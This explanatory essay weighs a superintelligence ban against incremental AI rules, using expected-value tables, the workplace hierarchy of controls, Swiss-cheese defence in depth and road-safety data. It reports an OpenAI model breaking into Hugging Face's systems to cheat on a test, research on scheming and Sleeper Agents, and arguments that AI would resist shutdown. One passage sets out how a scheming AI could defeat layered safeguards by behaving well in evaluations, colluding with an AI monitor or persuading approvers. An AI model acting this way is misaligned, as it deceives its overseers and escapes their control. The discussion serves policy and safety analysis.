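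One commenter agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. The commenter pointed out that generative AI was also a tiny share of the economy, and argued that what matters is how much people would gain if something became extremely cheap. If quinoa cost a thousandth of its present price, people would find new uses for it, such as burning it as fuel, and its share of the economy might grow enormously. Barnett admitted overstating the point, but replied that minerals are poor substitutes for most other things, since people can't eat them or use them to replace workers. This reply seems right, so the gap in benefits remains even after the correction.

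The commenter also doubted that leaving out the benefits was a misleading tactic. People who think catastrophe very likely don't expect the benefits to arrive, so they have little reason to discuss them. That is a reason to think the omission is honest, but a reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely still needs the comparison to include the benefits before deciding whether anyone should build AI.

Some of the benefits are already measurable. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes Microsoft AI's study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases,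 the scores were 80% and 47%. Real patients are harder to manage than simulated ones, but even a much smaller gap would matter in a hospital.

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, uses the asteroid comparison to argue against a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. He lists a devastating asteroid strike, runaway climate change, and mass starvation after a collapse of supply chains or power grids among the real threats to humanity. AI might help people prevent all of these, he argues, so hampering it might deprive them of the tools they need. He also points out that the AI someone could use to design a deadly virus might help others develop a vaccine quickly.

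Asteroids are the weakest item on Kaplan's list. The philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a century is 1 in a million from an asteroid and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. On those figures, nobody should accept more than a one-in-a-million risk from AI solely to eliminate the risk from asteroids, and a ten-year ban would expose people to only about a tenth of the century's asteroid risk. But Andrew Ng's estimate for AI is 1 in 10 million, ten times smaller than Ord's for asteroids, and anyone who accepts both should side with Kaplan. The reversed comparison therefore depends on a separate argument that the danger from AI is small.

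Kaplan argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, and Kaplan finds it reassuring that the model then completed its task and reported the results. But Stuart Russell worries that a capable machine will do harm by pursuing the objective people gave it, and this example fits that worry at least as well as it fits Kaplan's view.

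Kaplan also cites self-driving vehicles, which he says could cut the economic and social cost of road accidents by 80–90%, and Stanford researchers who told him that AI was speeding up their work. He credits the researchers' gains to "the current early wave of AI systems", so a ban confined to superintelligence might not affect those gains. But he argues that no test separates superintelligence, or research towards it, from the rest of advanced AI, and that an effective ban would have to take today's leading systems off the market too. If he is right, a ban would give up much more than its supporters suppose. The Sanders and Casar bill gives his argument some support, because it would cover AI that merely matches people.

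### Putting the benefits and the danger together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful AI system is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and not building is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the average value of building is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9, or 1 − 10*p*. Building and not building are therefore equally good on average when the risk is 10%.

If a delay halved this risk to 5% and reduced the benefit by 2%, the average result would be 0.95 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 9, or about 0.48. The delay would turn a bet that was barely worth taking into a good one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

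| Invented case | Build now | Delay first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, catastrophe costs 9, delay halves the risk | 0 | 0.48 |
| Catastrophe costs only 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophe costs 99 | −9.00 | −4.02 |
| Delay does not lower the risk | 0 | −0.02 |
| The risk is only 0.1% to begin with | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A rival builds during the delay, with a 15% risk | 0 | −0.50 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 99, delay helps, but the best choice is not to build at all. In the first case, a delay that lowered the risk from 10% to just 9.8% would be worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, a delay that halves the risk is worthwhile if the risk starts above about 0.4%. Someone as confident as Ng should not wait, but someone could be much less worried than Max Tegmark and still want to wait.

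Economists have tried to replace the invented 9 with something better grounded. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to human welfare, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not use it at all under either assumption. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure whether the real risk is closer to 1% or 2%.

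He found one important exception. Extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life may keep their value, so an AI that greatly lengthened lives could justify a much larger risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case on this exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. Because 170,000 people already die every day, he prefers to compare it to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

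Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 left. Building it would then raise average lifespan as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. In the table's units, the loss from a catastrophe is about 0.03 instead of 9. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes mostly from an assumption about medicine, and Bostrom says that his models do not on their own imply a policy.

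Those models still often favour some delay. Bostrom found reasons to launch early both when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety work to be most productive just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

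In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examined how productive safety research must be for a pause to work. In Gan's main scenario, developers have 30 months before a rival catches up to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. If they put all their computing power into safety, they need at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress. At half that rate, they would need more than 34 months and would miss the deadline. If safety research is productive enough, a developer that works on safety first and then resumes development can cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% at full speed, but customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years. Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 75% is that group's opinion.

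The deadline exists only because someone else might not wait. In the last row of the table, the careful developer pauses, the rival builds at greater risk, and everyone is worse off than if the careful developer had gone ahead. With those numbers, pausing is better than building now only if the rival is at least 51% likely to wait too. Zhang's satire makes this part of the companies' racing argument look sillier than it is, but the argument also gives them a strong reason to seek an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a joint moratorium can be in each rival power's own interest if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence would outweigh the value of supremacy. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could still drive the work underground, into military programmes or to less scrupulous developers.

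### When the loss is extinction

All these calculations average good and bad outcomes, and some people refuse to do that when one outcome is the end of humanity. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline.

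The taxi example doesn't count against averaging, because averaging also rules out the ride. A passenger with 40 years to live would give up nearly five months of life on average to save five minutes. Häggström has a better example for testing averaging. If a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 on average, which seems far too many for one product. If we also count the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in future, by one of Bostrom's older estimates, the average becomes 10 billion deaths. The verdict then depends almost entirely on whether possible future people count. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 very seriously, but is unwilling to decide the matter only by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

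Averages are also a better guide to bets that people can repeat, because later wins make up for earlier losses, but nothing can make up for extinction. Repeating a bet that risks extinction also raises the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström shows that if developers took that risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

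Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, although their average lifespan would be the same whether or not they took it. He therefore gives later years of life less weight, which lengthens the best delay somewhat. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this misses what people care about. In his view, most people would be appalled if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, and many care about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately left for later work.

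The heart patient also signs a consent form, and only the patient dies if the operation fails. Häggström concedes that the medical rule cannot be applied unchanged, because giving every person on Earth a veto would stop almost any large project. He instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them.

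## What does the comparison with protective equipment say about modest rules?

People who take the danger from advanced AI seriously may still prefer incremental measures, such as California's disclosure law, to a ban. Supporters of a ban therefore need to argue that such measures are not enough, and a comparison with protective equipment is a quick way to do so. A hard hat protects a builder from a falling brick but not from an asteroid. Likewise, a rule that is adequate for ordinary harms from AI, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

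The comparison is persuasive partly because the hard hat fails in several ways at once. It is far too weak, since a rocky asteroid 60 metres wide would arrive with roughly a million billion times the energy of a two-kilogram brick that falls two metres (about 40 joules). The hat is also designed for blows to the head, while an asteroid kills mostly by blast and heat. The wearer cannot learn from the failure and buy a better hat, and a builder who trusts the hat may not leave the area in time.

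A rule about AI could have any of these faults without the others, and the remedies differ. Legislators can fix a rule that is too weak by strengthening it, but that won't help if the rule addresses the wrong cause.

Safety equipment also appears in arguments for ordinary regulation. Peter Lewis, head of the research firm Essential, compares unregulated AI to a driverless car without brakes, seat belts or speed limits, according to AInauten's *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision*. Seat belts suit Lewis's purpose because car crashes are common and people often survive them. The other comparison, which involves a hat and an asteroid, supports a ban because of the asteroid rather than the safety equipment.

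### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists agree on where protective equipment belongs in what they call the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks five kinds of protection by how well they generally work.

Elimination comes first and removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks. Employers should check that the replacement brings no new dangers. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers. The best are part of the original design, and users cannot tamper with them. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an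 area. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, respirators and hard hats, comes last because it works only if workers use it correctly every time.

The CDC also advises that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage and can be the hardest to add to an existing process. This advice is the most useful part of the hierarchy for people who want to prohibit superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. Withdrawing a system that hospitals and banks already relied on would be much harder for governments than prohibiting it beforehand.

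Under the hierarchy, employers must still provide protective equipment while they develop better controls, and whenever other controls cannot make the work safe. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* acknowledges that "you can't eliminate every hazard", although employers should get as near the top of the hierarchy as they can. So anyone who opposes a disclosure law merely because it is not a ban has misread it.

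AI proposals fit the five levels only roughly.

| Level | Nearest AI proposal | Why the match is disputable |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A ban on superintelligence | It removes the hazard only if every developer obeys, and people disagree about which systems it should cover |
| Substitution | Building controllable "tool" AI instead | The tools may offer less, or developers may turn them into something more dangerous |
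| Engineering controls | Secure containment, built-in refusals, shutdown mechanisms | A capable system might get round them, which a toxic chemical never tries to do |
| Administrative controls | Disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | They reduce no danger until somebody acts on the information |
| Protective equipment | Stronger computer defences, stockpiles of vaccines | They may protect whole populations, whereas a hard hat protects one worker |

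The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the case for substitution in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to rule out uncontrollable general-purpose AI and superintelligence but encourage many other forms of AI, which he argues could provide almost everything people want from the technology. If he is right, a ban would sacrifice much less than Jerry Kaplan fears. But under the hierarchy, employers also have to examine the new risks of a substitute, which raises the question of what risks tool AI would bring. Aguirre says only that tool AI is probably manageable in principle.

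The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces the law to a state working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. On this mapping, those are administrative controls at most, not protective equipment. They may be closer to the hazard assessment that the CDC expects employers to carry out before they choose any equipment. Unlike a hard hat, an incident report provides information about the hazard, which might persuade a government that it needs a stronger rule.

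The choice of hierarchy also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses an international standard with three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The paper orders AI safeguards accordingly, starting with those that act on training data, then those that act on the model and the system around it, and finally those in wider society. Because the standard assumes that somebody is already designing the product, not building it isn't one of the steps. A regulator who adopts the CDC's hierarchy will first ask whether anyone should build advanced AI, whereas one who adopts this standard will look for the safest way to build it.

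People can disagree about what it means to eliminate a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats elimination as the first line of defence, but says it may not be possible for systems as complex as advanced AI. Its example is training a model on human ratings, which makes the model behave better but leaves a risk that users will trick it into harmful answers. An advocate of prohibition would reply that we can easily eliminate the hazard by not building the model. The paper's comparison with nuclear power helps explain the disagreement. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive leak, because the dangerous material is what makes it work, so a country can eliminate that risk only by doing without the plant.

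### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong cause

To show that a measure is too weak, a critic has to estimate how much risk it removes and how much it leaves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites research by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. The researchers reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, a far greater reduction than a hard hat offers against an asteroid.

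Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the system gets the opportunity to scheme and what happens when it does. If it had a 1% chance of scheming on each of 100 separate occasions, it would have a 63% chance of scheming at least once. Developers could accept that risk if they caught and corrected each attempt, but not if a single attempt could be fatal.

A measure can also be insufficient and still very valuable. A rule that lowered the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9% would still leave an appalling danger, but it would save 80 million lives on average. The hard hat comparison leaves out this possibility because the hat does nothing.

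The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no provision for responding to an emergency. It also worries that Congress could take years to update a federal version, and wants an agency to have the power to change which models and incidents the law covers. Legislators could fix these weaknesses without banning anything, and California's recommendations of November 2026 already include an emergency shutdown power.

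Competition is a harder problem. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that each developer gains by cutting slightly more corners than its rivals, since one more shortcut probably won't decide whether a catastrophe happens. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, had already rejected voluntary commitments in *Taking control* (2023). That paper proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system, a multinational body to develop advanced AI, and compulsory proof of safety before dangerous experiments.

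*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) offers a recent example. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The following week, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that a voluntary safeguard can disappear just when it is needed, but much weaker evidence against a law requiring companies to keep the safeguard. Competition would also tempt governments to cheat on a ban, so Amadori's argument supports enforcement more clearly than it supports prohibition.

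A measure aimed at the wrong cause fails however strictly officials enforce it, just as a dust mask fails against carbon monoxide. The economist James Broughel made this complaint in Forbes in 2024 about SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor later vetoed. He thought it was unlikely to have any meaningful effect on the risk of extinction, whether from unintended consequences or deliberate misuse. Someone who agrees could conclude that legislators should either drop such bills or pass something much stricter.

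The most detailed version of the complaint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* compares current training methods to teaching a tiger not to eat its trainer. The tiger learns which acts bring punishment but does not come to care whether the trainer lives. MIRI argues that tests of behaviour cannot reveal this problem in an AI system, because a system that wanted power would behave well until it had a real chance to take it. If so, the tests that a rule requires companies to run would measure how a model behaves without revealing its aims.

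MIRI supports this with Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research from January 2024, in which a model hid secret instructions during evaluations. The researchers had planted the instructions, so the experiment shows that deception can survive testing but not how often it arises unprompted. MIRI adds that the first systems to attempt such deception are bad at it. Tests may therefore still catch much of it, although they could become less reliable as models improve.

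Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main problem is the power superintelligence would give people, including the ability to make dangerous technologies more easily. On that view, a rule that made every AI system perfectly obedient would leave most of the danger. Critics who agree that a rule addresses the wrong cause may therefore disagree about what the right one is.

### When the first failure is the last

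Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI's central objection to modest rules is that nobody can do this with superintelligence, because some mistakes would kill everyone. Its argument for expecting such a mistake has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability but will go far beyond it.
2. Very capable systems will pursue goals persistently, as a chess program pursues a win.
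3. Developers do not know how to give a system the goals they intend, so it will probably have others.
4. A system with the wrong goals will treat people as obstacles, and will resist correction or shutdown.
5. It will be able to defeat them.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. For an argument with five steps to reach 90%, each step must have about a 98% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. If each step had an 80% chance instead, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. That would still be an extraordinary risk, so a reader can reject MIRI's confidence and accept much of its case for strong measures.

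Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the same reasoning to the 2023 pause letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long as the 60-odd years researchers had spent reaching AI's current abilities, or about 30 years. He argued that a six-month pause would be far too short, and that people who got it wrong the first time would "not get to learn from [their] mistakes". The 30-year estimate is an argument from lead time, like Stuart Russell's. His separate claim that the first failure would be fatal matters more for rules on incident reporting, which work only if smaller failures come first.

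Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that smaller failures would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it. They think any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system and might prompt the wrong response. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, governments might take no action against superintelligence. They recommend acting on existing warnings. In September, Miotti (2026) likewise urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

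An essay in Persuasion gives a different reason to act soon, which is that governments may lose the ability to monitor the development of superintelligence. They can monitor it today because it takes huge industrial facilities, but better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. The essay therefore calls for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. The possible loss of monitoring is a reason to start early even if the first failure would be survivable. But the same trend would eventually make a ban unenforceable, unless governments also restricted the chips and the research.

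MIRI wants the ban to last until developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend. But its most urgent request is for an "off switch", the practical ability to halt development. Governments would identify the developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, and settle who can order a shutdown. MIRI points out that the same arrangements would help with less serious accidents. So someone who thinks a ban is premature could still support much of this work.

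Other people expect failures to be survivable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, asserts that humanity can survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals and that detecting problems matters more than preventing them. If so, incident reporting would be among the most useful rules. Dean Ball, a former White House official who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

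Reacting to AI failures after they happen has worked so far. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test, people survived the failure and could study it. MIRI can fairly reply that this model was far from superintelligent. The incident is some evidence that today's systems will give useful warnings, but it isn't evidence that the warnings will continue once systems are capable enough to hide their failures.

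### Safety measures that do harm

A hard hat could be worse than useless if it persuaded someone to stay in the path of an asteroid, and a modest rule could do harm if it made people complacent. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, Soares and Yudkowsky describe meeting policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. Each group may leave the work to the other. Soares and Yudkowsky are reporting their impressions of general complacency, not the effect of any particular law. To show that a disclosure law does harm by reassuring people, a critic would need evidence that companies or officials took fewer precautions because of it.

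Safety measures can also do harm without misleading anyone. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They argue that some AI safety work may resemble the chalk. If a serious failure is bound to happen eventually, and more powerful systems cause more harm when they fail, then delaying the failure while systems grow more powerful makes it worse.

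Suppose an AI failure is certain without the measure and would kill 10,000 people, while a failure with the measure would kill 10 million. The measure saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of failure below 0.1%. If the later failure would kill 100,000, the measure only has to reduce the chance below 10%. The argument is strongest when danger grows much faster than safety. Cappelen and colleagues expect this because near-perfect safety requires precision and depends on fallible people, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random.

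They present the argument as a puzzle because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments. They also consider the reply that people could soften the fall, as a net would for the climber. Another option is to tell the climber to come down, which is the elimination level of the hierarchy and avoids the choice between a low fall and a high one.

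The argument applies best to research that makes AI both safer and more useful. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* applies it to the whole field in its title, while Nielsen claims only that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Training on human ratings is a plausible example, since it made chatbots both more polite and easier to sell. The argument fits disclosure laws poorly, because publishing a plan for managing risk does not make a model more powerful.

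### The disputed hazard

Opponents of prohibition can accept that hard hats don't stop asteroids but deny that AI resembles one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI suddenly leaps far ahead of people. They think detailed planning beyond the changes they can foresee would be futile, like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. If AI develops gradually enough for people to adapt, its harms will be more like falling bricks, and modest rules may be what people need.

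The hard hat comparison cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that AI, like an asteroid, could cause extinction suddenly and irreversibly. People who already believe this will agree that a modest rule is not enough, but the comparison gives doubters no new reason to change their minds. MIRI's five steps do offer reasons, which critics can examine one at a time. MIRI lists relying too much on analogies as a common error people make about AI. It still uses analogies with tigers and chess programs, but mainly to explain claims it argues for separately.

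Employers are supposed to assess the hazards of a workplace before they choose equipment. With AI, the assessors disagree enormously. Andrew Ng's and Max Tegmark's figures, for example, are far apart. But a person who is unsure can prepare for both kinds of harm. Someone who thinks AI's harms will probably be ordinary, but sees a 10% chance of something far worse, has good reason both to support incident reporting now and to prepare an off switch.

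## Can many modest measures add up to enough?

A hard hat is a single safeguard, but supporters of incremental measures for AI usually want several at once, such as tests before release, limits on what a system can access, monitoring and incident reporting. They accept that each will sometimes fail, but expect the others to make up for it.

Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. The report illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese.

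The Swiss cheese model comes from the British psychologist James Reason. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each safeguard in a hospital or power station to a slice whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, which are hard to foresee. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which managers can find and fix before an accident. To find them, organisations need people to report mishaps and near misses. Reason thought the complete absence of such reporting in the Soviet Union had played a crucial part in the Chernobyl disaster. This is a good argument for incident reporting laws like California's, whether or not anyone also bans superintelligence.

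### The arithmetic of layers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes five steps for preventing a catastrophe: evaluate an AI system, limit its autonomy and access, authorise its actions, monitor it, and intervene if something goes wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that each safeguard fails half the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%, which is lower than the 5% failure rate of a single safeguard that works 95% of the time.

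But safeguards may share a weakness, so that one event or flaw defeats several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from experience at commercial power plants that such failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable, since they can defeat built-in redundancy.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a common cause defeats all five safeguards, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that all five fail is then 20% + (80% × 3.1%), or 22.5%, about seven times the 3.1% chance without a common cause. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

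| Invented case | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Five independent safeguards | 3.1% |
| The same five, with a 20% chance of a common cause | 22.5% |
| Add a sixth safeguard with the same weakness | 21.3% |
| Add five more safeguards with the same weakness | 20.1% |
| Add a sixth safeguard that the common cause cannot defeat | 11.3% |
| Keep the five, but cut the chance of the common cause to 5% | 8.0% |

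When a single cause could defeat every safeguard, doubling the number of such safeguards hardly helps, while adding one that the cause can't defeat halves the danger. A legislator with a long list of modest rules should therefore ask what could defeat them all.

### An AI system as the common cause

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that Reason's model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an older model for the same reason. Reason knew that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, but he was writing about tired nurses and badly designed equipment, not about an opponent who looks for holes in the safeguards.

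A capable AI system that worked against its safeguards could defeat all five in turn. It would behave well during the evaluation, so its developers would give it more access and the people who authorise its actions would trust it. If the monitor were another AI system, the two might collude, or the first might learn what the monitor overlooks. Without an alarm, nobody would intervene. All five layers would fail because the system concealed its aims.

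Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far safety methods share weaknesses. They checked seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe against seven conditions that might make those methods fail. One condition, scheming that emerges early in a model's development, could undermine five of the seven methods, including training on human ratings. The exceptions were debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals.

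The methods that fit easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI had few weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it. Combining debate with editing a model's internal representations would be easier to adopt, but nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring, safety tests and regulation. Their results are a reason to doubt that combining many training methods is as safe as it looks, but they are weak evidence about safeguards outside the model.

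Commercial pressure could also be a common cause of failure, even if no AI is scheming. A company in a hurry might shorten its tests, understaff its monitoring team and put off shutting down a profitable system. James Reason would have called this a latent condition. The law can do more about it than about a scheming AI, because an inspector can check whether a company has staffed its monitoring team.

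Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an AI system could defeat every layer. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call deception an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and give a model access only to what it needs for its task. Many defences lie outside the AI. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous genetic material can apply the same check whoever placed the order.

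Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. This argument is a good answer to the fear of a clumsy, over-literal machine, but a weak one to the fear of a system that behaves properly until the stakes are high, because that system would pass every earlier trial.

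The disagreement is then about how many safeguards an AI system could influence. Many of the outside defences depend on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. If they are wrong, a system could persuade people to approve actions they should reject, as well as deceive its testers.

### What seat belts and vehicle standards achieved

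Road safety is a good test of the layered approach because governments have been adding measures and counting deaths for more than half a century. More than 52,000 people died on US roads in 1970 and about 36,000 in 2019, even though more people were driving by then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety* puts the 2019 fatality rate at a quarter of the 1970 rate.

Vehicle standards account for much of the improvement. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Their estimated cost was roughly $1 trillion, and their estimated benefits, including the value of a better quality of life, were $17.3 trillion. These totals somewhat overstate the effect of regulation because they include features that manufacturers supplied voluntarily. Simons, Blincoe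 and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute 63% of the net benefits to the legal requirements.

The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of these, more than any other technology. Seat belts don't prevent crashes, and they are the closest thing in a car to personal protective equipment, which ranks last in the hierarchy of controls. Features that protect people during a crash accounted for more than 90% of the lives saved. A measure can therefore rank low in the hierarchy and still do more good than any other, as long as people can survive the accident.

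These gains took a long time. Seat belts became mandatory in new US vehicles in 1968 (24/7 Wall St., 2022), but no state required people to wear them until New York passed a law in 1984. NHTSA (2015) estimates that safety technologies saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. The agency had put the total up to 2002 at 328,551, and nearly half of the lives saved over the 53 years to 2012 came in the last ten. Drivers were slow to replace old cars and to change their habits. Belt use rose from 66% to 91% over about 30 years.

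Enforcement also mattered, though its effect is harder to separate from that of the belts. Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others allow a fine only if police stopped the driver for something else. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that laws allowing stops for belts alone worked better.

### Does protection invite risk?

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety standards had not reduced road deaths. He claimed that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, so extra crashes and pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside cars.

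Later evidence is mostly against him. Cohen and Einav compared belt use and deaths across US states over time, and found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. But they estimated a considerably smaller benefit than NHTSA did, so the official figures for seat belts may be too high.

Two other findings do little to show whether safety equipment makes drivers more reckless. Kahane reports that the measured effectiveness of belts, air bags and stability control has stayed fairly stable over the years. This shows that the equipment keeps working, but reckless driving would cause more crashes without making the equipment less effective. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that people outside vehicles have recently made up a growing share of road deaths. Peltzman might have predicted that, but the share would also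 rise if cars became safer for the people inside them and driving didn't change.

The same worry applies to AI if a company responds to passing a safety test by giving its model more freedom. This resembles the argument that chalk helps a doomed climber fall from higher up. AI companies may be more prone to this effect than drivers, because a reckless driver risks his own life, while most of the harm from a reckless launch would fall on other people. But regulators can watch a few large developers much more closely than police can watch millions of drivers. The evidence from roads suggests that people should check for the effect in each case rather than assume it cancels out the benefit.

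Road safety also shows how much danger can remain after modest measures succeed. Cutting a fatality rate by three-quarters is a great success when the remaining deaths are separate accidents. If modest rules cut a 10% chance of human extinction by the same proportion, the remaining 2.5% would still mean 200 million deaths on average.

### Learning from accidents

Road safety improved partly because there were so many crashes to study, none of which stopped engineers from improving later cars. Kahane and other analysts measure the effect of a new feature by comparing deaths in cars of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added it. They then check the result against later vehicles. The method requires data from many crashes, and the United States had 30,800 fatal ones in 2012 alone.

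Companies and regulators can learn about many harms from AI by comparing outcomes under different rules and safeguards, the method that showed seat belts were worth having. For example, chatbots give bad medical advice often enough for researchers to compare one safeguard with another. But nobody can compare extinction rates before and after a rule came into force, so this method can't be used for the danger that most worries supporters of a ban.

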